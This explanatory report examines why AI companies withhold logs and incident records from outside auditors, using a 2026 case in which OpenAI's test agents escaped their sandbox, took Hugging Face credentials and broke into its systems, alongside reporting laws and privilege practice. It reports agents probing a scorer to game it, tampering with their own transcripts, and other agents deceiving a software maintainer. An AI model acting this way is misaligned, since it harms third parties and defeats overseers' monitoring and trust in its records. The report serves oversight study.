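# Why AI companies withhold logs and incident records from outside auditors

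## The records, the people who ask for them, and three explanations of withholding

AI companies keep logs, which are automatic records of what an AI system received, produced and did. When a system causes harm or escapes its limits, these logs and the documents that staff write afterwards are the main evidence of what happened. Outside auditors (people or organizations that examine a company's systems or conduct but don't work for it) usually see only part of that evidence. Written rules may forbid the company to share the rest. Its staff may have learned not to share such records with outsiders, or its managers may have decided that sharing them would do the company more harm than good.

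The running example is a breach in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that act through software tools) on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, starting on July 8, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of its production systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

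### What one event leaves behind

Hugging Face had to start from a log of commands run, requests made and files touched. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which staff used to rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had reached. They could not tell which model was responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length a later reconstruction covering about 17,600 actions. To get that far, Hugging Face matched its platform logs against logs from a code sandbox the agent had used. Attributing the attack required records from both companies. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

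Motive is harder to infer from actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reported that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had moved rather cautiously. These were reasonable inferences from what the agents did.

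METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on fuller material. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript logged one agent's run, including the reasoning text the agent wrote before acting. They counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They had already worked out how to generate the "flag" that counts as proof of success, but their reasoning text repeatedly expressed worry that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily,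 if at all, to find answer keys.

The remedy depends on what the agents are after. A company can hide the answers better if agents want those, but it has a problem with its oversight if they are studying how to fool the scorer. A downloaded benchmark file looks the same in an action log in both cases. Still, even those who had the reasoning text disagreed. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, described agents that looked to cheat by finding the solutions online.

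In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out more generally which records help investigators identify which causes. User prompts and outside material such as web pages help identify causes in the agent's surroundings. System documentation and change logs help identify causes in how developers built the agent. The agent's reasoning text and the record of its responses and actions help with both, and also with errors in how it handled information. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant leak confidential data. From the public advisories, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish hidden commands from its user's requests or had distinguished them and followed the commands anyway.

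*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) likewise separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why, and uses words like "believed" to describe the reasoning text, without making claims about a mind behind it. That caution seems right, because Ezell and colleagues point out that written reasoning does not always match what produced the action, and that training which penalises bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Transcripts can also be false. In at least 96 of those METR examined, agents had tampered with the record of their own tool use, so that a command to print one word appeared to return another. METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique, but could not exclude subtler ones.

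To learn what people at the company knew, an auditor also needs the monitoring alerts, which are dated notices that a detection tool has fired. On June 27 a tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep, a probe for open network connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert, on July 5, led responders to discover that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. An auditor who knew only of the July 19 alert that finally led OpenAI to the breach might have blamed the detection tools instead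 of asking about the decisions that followed the earlier alerts.

The answer would be in the incident record, which staff write after an event to document what happened, why, and how they responded. OpenAI's published report gives the June 27 advice in one sentence. It adds that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". An auditor cannot judge from that sentence whether this was an understandable mistake, because that depends on what the responders wrote down, whom they told, and what those people replied.

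Public summaries come last, and in this case OpenAI kept adding to them. OpenAI (2026) posted its first notice on July 21 and updated it on July 29 to acknowledge that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. On August 26 it released a 37-page technical report alongside a 91-page report from METR and Redwood, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. Researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* thought this went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately notified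 Hugging Face of the newly flagged activity. The August report does mention an agent using someone's exposed token that day to look for a file. Readers can't tell from the public documents whether it should have mentioned more, because that depends on what the May 13 logs contain.

### Why the records are incomplete even inside the company

Some logs no longer exist by the time an auditor asks for them. Ezell and colleagues recorded that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Under a 30-day limit, a log from May 13 would have been deleted by June 12, more than five weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. But those terms covered customers' use, and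 the breach happened in OpenAI's own research environment, where the company had kept enough records to date the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to April 20.

Some records are also lost by accident. The computing containers that ran the agents sometimes reset and wiped recent activity, and METR estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The copy of the message board dated from July 20, after agents had obtained administrator rights over a cluster running Artifactory. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board, but could not rule it out.

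The surviving records may contain information that outsiders should not have. Activity logs can hold names, addresses and private conversations, so Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted versions in incident reports and keeping fuller logs for investigators who ask. Logs of an attack also contain working passwords. Hugging Face ran its analysis with an openly available model on its own machines, at first because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the work. It saw a further benefit in keeping the stolen credentials on those machines. A company that cites privacy or security when it declines to share a log may therefore be giving a true reason, though it may also be a convenient one. Redaction or supervised access on the company's premises would address much of the concern.

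A company can keep logs without monitoring them closely. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning text for signs of misconduct, but by its own account it had focused them more on internal coding work than on research workloads like the ExploitGym runs. After the breach, it set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has tools. It also reviewed millions of past runs and claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood did not check this hindsight estimate, because they had not agreed to examine the effectiveness of safeguards.

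The amount of material is also an obstacle. A single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), which puts the whole set in the billions. The copy of the message board held about 20 million files and directories, of which some 1.2 million were entries that agents had written to each other. No team of three could read this in six days. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI supplied free. The model missed data and reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and the investigators said they could not exclude that it had misled them on purpose. Full access would not have solved this, because an auditor also needs time, computing power and preferably a model from another company.

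AI companies decide how long to keep logs and which activity to monitor, often long before anyone asks for records. When an auditor is told that no record exists, the reason is one of those earlier decisions. The company may have been following a privacy rule or an unexamined habit, and in some cases it may have wanted to avoid holding evidence that could do damage later. An explanation of withholding therefore has to cover the records a company never made as well as the ones it declines to hand over.

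### How outsiders obtain them

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood, agreed with them on the questions and dates, and could redact what they published. Embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a company for a time, are in the same position for longer.

More often, an auditor works under contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so through individually drafted contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. A contract may cover only some kinds of records. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records, from technical information,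 such as logs and code. They wrote about auditors inside the company, but an outside auditor can also receive only one kind, and so learn what the agents did but not what the staff decided, or the reverse.

A regulator can demand only the records that a statute entitles it to. Whether any law required OpenAI to report this breach is a separate question. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when one side can force the other to hand over documents, requires somebody to sue. It also excludes material protected by legal privilege, which covers certain communications with lawyers and some work done at their direction. OpenAI's report lists the security firm CrowdStrike among experts "retained to assist counsel", which can bring their work under privilege.

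Wiedermann-Moeller needed none of these routes, and neither did Hugging Face at first, because the agents had left traces on machines that OpenAI did not own. But when an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, outsiders have no traces of their own to work from.

The route affects how much an auditor can vouch for. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now every auditor relies partly on the company's account of what it has handed over.

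### Three explanations, and a way to tell them apart

Suppose an auditor asks a company for the full internal record of an alert like the one on June 27, and the company declines. The reason may be a formal barrier, which is a law, contract or company policy that forbids disclosure or penalizes it. It may instead be institutional culture, the shared, unwritten expectations that guide what people tell outsiders when written rules leave them a choice. In that case nothing prohibits sending the record, but nobody at the company has ever sent one or proposes to start. Or the refusal may be calculated withholding, in which someone considers the request, expects the record to appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper, sees little to gain, and decides against sending it.

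These refusals look alike from outside, and the reasons a company gives do not settle why it refused, because "we can't" is more comfortable to say than "we would rather not". Better evidence is whether companies' practices vary under the same rules, and whether they change when the rules change.

| Explanation | If the rules stay the same | If the rules change |
|---|---|---|
| Formal barrier | Organisations under the same rules disclose much the same things | Disclosure changes soon afterwards, and about as far as the new rule allows |
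| Institutional culture | Organisations, or teams within one, differ according to their habits, even where little is at stake | Disclosure lags, and people meet the letter of the new rule while old habits persist |
| Calculated withholding | The same organisation discloses more in some cases than in others, depending on what the record would cost it | Disclosure changes only as far as the new rule alters costs and benefits |

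If withholding varies while the rules stay the same, that counts against the formal explanation but doesn't show whether the cause is calculation or habit. A company that withholds harmless records as firmly as embarrassing ones seems to be acting out of habit. If it shares the harmless ones and withholds the rest, calculation is more likely. Responses to a safe harbour, a legal promise that information reported in good faith will not be used to punish or sue the reporter, can also help distinguish the two. Calculating organisations should respond quickly if lawsuits were their main worry, and hardly at all if they feared competitors or bad press. Where culture is the obstacle, reports should rise slowly, and more where managers visibly welcome them.

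The test has weaknesses. Companies write their own policies and draft most of their own contracts, so a formal barrier may record an earlier calculation. Statutes are a clearer case because companies cannot repeal them. Rules also tend to change after disasters, which shift habits and costs at the same time. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the public record of AI incidents includes only those that were disclosed, so a rise in reports after a new law could mean more candour or more incidents.

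Such evidence is easy to read too much into, as the Hugging Face breach shows. OpenAI published a short notice on July 21 and a detailed report on August 26. The company was still investigating when METR's team visited, and any company that is learning more will publish more under all three explanations. So even if the rules binding OpenAI stayed the same over those five weeks, the added detail doesn't show that formal barriers are only part of the explanation. A fairer comparison needs several organisations with similar knowledge and obligations, or one organisation before and after a rule changed.

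More than one explanation can apply to a single request. A privacy law may cover the user data in a log, while the company withholds the alert history out of habit and the incident record on a lawyer's advice. One explanation can also give way to another over time. For example, a company might decide after a lawsuit that sharing logs is too risky and write a policy against it. New employees learn the policy as the way things are done, and they still don't share logs years later, when the legal risk has passed and the policy has lapsed. Repealing the policy earlier would have changed little for those employees, and a survey of their attitudes would miss the lawsuit that started the practice.

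## What the law can demand from AI companies, and what it leaves out

AI companies often break no law when they withhold logs from auditors, because no law entitles the auditors or anyone else to those logs.

In the United States, three state laws come closest to creating a right of access. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face five days later. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's could have applied to the breach.

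*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, since the laws share a definition of what developers must report but differ on deadlines and audits.

### One definition, tested on one breach

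All three laws cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives that term four meanings, which New York and Illinois repeat:

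- **Weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), or changing or copying them out without authority, where death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

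A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

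*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the July Hugging Face breach and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

The weights and loss-of-control categories both require a death or an injury. The breach caused neither, so it doesn't qualify under either category, even though the agents had clearly left the environment OpenAI built for them. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable under the weights category unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

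The catastrophe category comes closer to covering this attack. It includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that no human directed the attack, although people had built the environment and set the tasks. The agents had therefore done both, but the damage fell far short of the $1 billion threshold. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. In New York and Illinois, a fall in a company's share price would not count towards the threshold.

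That leaves deception, which requires several conditions to hold at once. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence then showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evidence for deception is stronger now that METR has reported that the agents worried about the scorer and tampered with transcripts. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that METR found only small tests of such tampering, and that these tests did not subvert anything.

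The condition about evaluations is probably met. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking could make an agent's actions more harmful, but so could most improvements in AI, and a break-in with no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties. A regulator could reply, with some force, that legislators named autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and that these agents had just done both. But the statutes give no baseline for judging whether risk has "increased". OpenAI's duty to report was doubtful, though not clearly absent.

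Other incidents that summer fit the definition even less well. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute in late July, in which agents created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The agents were deceiving the maintainer, but the statutes count deception only when it is directed at the developer.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer must establish that a model was deceptive, and that the deception shows increased risk, before it has to tell anyone, even though reports are meant to help others reach such judgments. They would have developers report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. A company can usually recognise these without determining what an agent was trying to do. In response to the concern that a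 wider duty would produce too many trivial reports, they argue that it would add little work because the current report is so short, and they would allow periodic and aggregated reporting.

### What a report contains and who may read it

The state reporting forms call for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In the table, New York's entries come from the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and Illinois's come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

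| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
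| First readers | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Possible later readers | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies | Exempt |
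| First anonymised summary | 2027 | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The developer could have met these requirements with a few lines about the Hugging Face breach. It would not have had to mention the June 27 alert, attach a transcript or explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

If California's duty did apply, and the 15 days began on July 20, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents, the report was due by August 4. A minimal report would probably have added nothing to the notice OpenAI published on July 21. The New York and Illinois wording is a little stricter, because a company can't postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding. Under that wording, a regulator might have asked whether OpenAI already knew enough to start the reporting period on July 5, when responders found the Artifactory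 takeover.

The readers do not include outside auditors or companies harmed by an incident. Members of the public may file their own reports, as Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller could have done with what he found about May 13. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

The exemptions from public-records requests limit what people can get from the state. The reporting provisions don't prohibit a developer from giving an auditor the same report or the logs behind it, so a company that relies on these provisions to withhold records is choosing to withhold them.

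Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default. These summaries could tell officials about systems that nobody outside the company has seen. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed the internal assessments from its public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries instead. Arnold and Llerena complain that some states restrict officials from sharing what they learn from these summaries, even with the federal government. The complaint applies to California and Illinois, where the provisions on sharing material with other authorities cover incident reports but not these summaries. New York allows its office to share both.

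The laws give little help to outsiders who go to court. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither law lets an injured party sue over a violation, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need some other legal claim to reach discovery. According to the California analysis, SB 53's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

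A company takes a greater risk by giving a false account than by staying silent. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company that says nothing about an incident breaks this rule only if its silence makes another of its statements misleading.

People who see records inside a company may also lack protection if they pass them on. Illinois protects "covered employees", who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. The California amendments removed contractors from that state's whistleblower protections. An embedded evaluator working under contract could therefore see the relevant logs but have no protection under these provisions for reporting what they show.

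New York has the most room to demand more. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the new office to consider further reporting requirements, expressly including information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore require a fuller incident record without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions each year, including "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident".

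### Illinois's audits

Only Illinois requires developers to give outside auditors access to their records. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

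Whether the auditor may see incident records depends on how one reads the Act. The audit tests compliance with Section 10, which covers safety frameworks and public transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. On a narrow reading, the company could argue that its incident reports fall outside the audit. But Section 10 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor can hardly check this without looking at how the company handled some alerts. Lawmakers also seem to have assumed that the Act's audits would cover incident reporting, because under another provision a federal law can replace the Act only if it requires audits of incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

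The broader reading seems better, but an auditor may have to argue for it, because the Act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary when the company and auditor disagree. The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits can protect working passwords and trade secrets, but they would make it slow to study an incident with as many transcripts as the Hugging Face breach.

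The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and state what kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact the copy to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy on the same grounds. The public might not learn what happened in a particular incident, but the auditor's description of what it reviewed should at least show whether that included any logs.

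California and New York both considered requiring annual audits, but neither state's final law includes them. A 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual audit requirement that was still in New York's bill in December 2025. Both laws require large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but do not require them to give any third party their logs.

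### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how signatories should do it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, a signatory must send its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the related documentation for at least five years.

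Reports under the Code must contain much more than the American reports. A signatory must give a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and a root-cause analysis. If the Hugging Face breach had qualified, and the deadlines had run from July 20, the first report would have been due between July 22 and August 4. OpenAI would eventually have had to explain the cause, and an honest analysis could hardly have left out the June 27 alert. The regulator would still have received the company's account of that alert, because the Code's list of required contents does not include the responders' messages or the transcripts.

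Both the EU Act and SB 53 require reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, described enforcement of the EU Act as still to come, so even a reportable breach at that time would have preceded enforcement.

The Act also gives the European Commission separate powers to request information from model providers and to evaluate their models, so an official who reads about an unexplained alert in one of the Code's reports can ask for more. The Code's reporting duties give outside auditors no such right. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets information go to countries that have confidentiality agreements with the Commission and member states, and they would like American officials to use this route.

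### Where disclosure remains voluntary

H.R. 9333, a bill before Congress by mid-June 2026, would define the many terms people use for AI failures, including "vulnerability", "hazard", "security incident" and "adverse event", and set out a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, welcomed its "voluntary starting points" a week after it was introduced. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents because they already have working systems for collecting security data, whereas records of harm expose companies to lawsuits and so meet more political resistance. This may well be the most practical way to start, but a voluntary scheme would not oblige a company to report an incident it preferred to keep quiet.

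A federal law could still change the state rules. All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following a designated federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but the California and Illinois provisions contain no such condition. A strong federal law might therefore send some reports to the federal government instead of those two states, without requiring the reports to include more information.

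Companies share some safety information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used. In a survey whose latest entries date from October 2025, the Institute also looked for frameworks that companies had adopted for reporting serious incidents, and recorded "no information found" for those four companies and xAI. OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal response plans, including thresholds for escalating an incident and staff on call. Such plans tell employees whom to alert inside the company, but they needn't provide for telling anyone outside it.

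The table compares how the four regimes treat the main kinds of record. The EU column covers incident reports under the Code and excludes anything the Commission might request separately.

| Record | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and transcripts | No duty to hand over | No duty yet; the new office could consider one | Auditor only, if reasonably necessary, from 2028 | Not listed; the company describes events in its own words |
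| Monitoring alerts | No duty to hand over | No duty yet; the new office could consider one | Auditor only, if reasonably necessary, from 2028 | Indirectly, through the timeline and root-cause analysis |
| Internal incident record | Short statement to the state, if the incident qualifies | Short statement to the state, if the incident qualifies; the office could consider asking for more | Short statement to the state, if the incident qualifies; auditor may see more from 2028 | Chain of events, corrective action and root cause, if the incident qualifies |
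| Assessment of risk from internal use | Confidential summary to the state | Confidential summary to the state | Confidential summary to the state | Not part of incident reporting |
| Outside audit report | None required | None required | Annual from 2028; redacted copy published | Not part of incident reporting |

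## The view that formal rules prevent disclosure

Few laws require an AI company to show its logs to an outside auditor, and several others can put the company at legal risk if it does. People who hold the formal view think these risks explain most refusals. A manager who wants to help an auditor may still refuse on a lawyer's advice, because a document about harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, and sharing a document with outsiders can end its legal protection.

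The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, takes much the same position in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that sharing safety information depends on trust, and that its value falls quickly if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing out to competitors. It adds that uncertainty about what they may legally share makes this worse. The Forum also warns against schemes in which sharing information would itself trigger a duty to report to the government, because organisations would then "rationally limit what they share". The Forum represents companies that hold the logs and would have to comply with any new reporting duty.

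Losing ground to competitors is a business cost, and it would remain if every legal obstacle disappeared. The other fears do depend on rules.

### Evidence for a future plaintiff

A person suing over an injury must show that harm occurred. An incident record describes the harm and its cause, and is written by the people best placed to know. In American federal courts, each side can demand any relevant document that isn't privileged, if the demand is proportionate to the case. If an engineer writes that colleagues saw an alert and let the run continue, a plaintiff may read that sentence to a jury.

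McGregor thinks this is why companies have contributed so little to shared collections of AI incidents, including his own AI Incident Database. He thinks the danger is growing, and points to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. He also cites Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and product liability suits against OpenAI. As courts start to treat software as a product that can be defective, the companies that best understand AI failures have more reason not to describe them in writing.

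According to McGregor, many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident". He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but a later auditor might find the requirements but no account of the events behind them.

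Calling an incident record a bug report gives limited protection, because a plaintiff can demand relevant bug reports too. A bug report is less damaging mainly because it may omit who was hurt or why, which also makes it less useful to an auditor.

McGregor's argument therefore explains missing incident records better than it explains withheld logs. A plaintiff can demand an existing log whether or not an auditor has seen it. Showing the log to an auditor still adds some risk, because a plaintiff could also seek the auditor's notes and report, and a published finding might alert someone who would otherwise never have sued.

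*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good documentation can reduce a company's liability. American courts judge negligence partly by what a reasonable company would have done, even if nobody in the industry does it. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. Kierans and colleagues think a court could treat voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of reasonable practice. A company that had documented how it followed the framework would then have a defence. They also cite research on nuclear power in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce liability.

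This argument is persuasive for records that show care, such as test plans and risk assessments. It's less persuasive for a record showing that staff missed a warning, and Kierans and colleagues argue that many AI companies already fall short of the standards a court might apply. A lawyer could accept their argument and still advise a client to document its safety tests thoroughly but write little about its failures.

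### How lawyers keep breach findings off paper

The best evidence of how these rules work in practice comes from cybersecurity, where companies have investigated break-ins under them for years. Attorney-client privilege covers communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with a consultant the lawyer hires to help. Work-product immunity covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both protections are easier to claim when a lawyer hires and directs the investigators, so lawyers often run the whole response to a breach.

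A company can lose these protections, or "waive" them, by sharing the documents. Showing a privileged communication to any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose and may survive unless the document goes to an adversary. Courts disagree about whether giving documents to an auditor or a regulator waives either protection.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what lawyers do about this. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators (who work out how a break-in happened), insurers, regulators and others. They found many of the law firms through insurers' lists of approved firms. Early discussions showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or drive them away, so one researcher took notes while another asked questions. They then sent all interviewees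 a summary of the findings and made minor corrections.

About half of the 23 lawyers normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. A lawyer said that plaintiffs fight hard for such reports, so "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'"

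When investigators wrote a report, lawyers influenced its content. One lawyer's rule was "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers wanted no written recommendations, because a client who followed three of nine recommendations and then suffered another breach would look negligent. Lawyers were also more willing to ask for a report when the client's security had been good, so the documented breaches are probably the less embarrassing ones.

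Lawyers also controlled conversations. Some required investigators to copy them on every email, and many limited discussion of the findings to a small group of decision-makers. The employees who knew the systems best might join a call, answer a question and then have to leave. Investigators complained that this slowed their work and that lawyers garbled the technical advice they passed on.

Outsiders received very little. Insurers almost never got written findings, even when they were paying for the investigation. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't let insurers keep copies or photograph the screen. Lawyers were more likely to refuse external auditors than any other outsiders in the study, and some cited the chance that an auditor would request a report as a reason not to produce one. They would answer factual questions aloud. When one auditor asked whether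 a breach had reached the system that held financial records, the lawyer said no and offered no evidence.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They also didn't interview companies' in-house general counsel, who might have given different reasons. Still, investigators, insurers and regulators all reported that written findings were hard to get, and many of the lawyers readily explained why.

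### The Capital One ruling

Many of those lawyers said they had become more cautious because of two court decisions, especially one about the American bank Capital One. Since 2015, the bank had had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate any breach of its systems. In July 2019, the bank confirmed a data breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. A new agreement then put Mandiant under the law firm's direction but described the same work. Mandiant gave its report to the law firm in September, and the report later went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's outside accountant.

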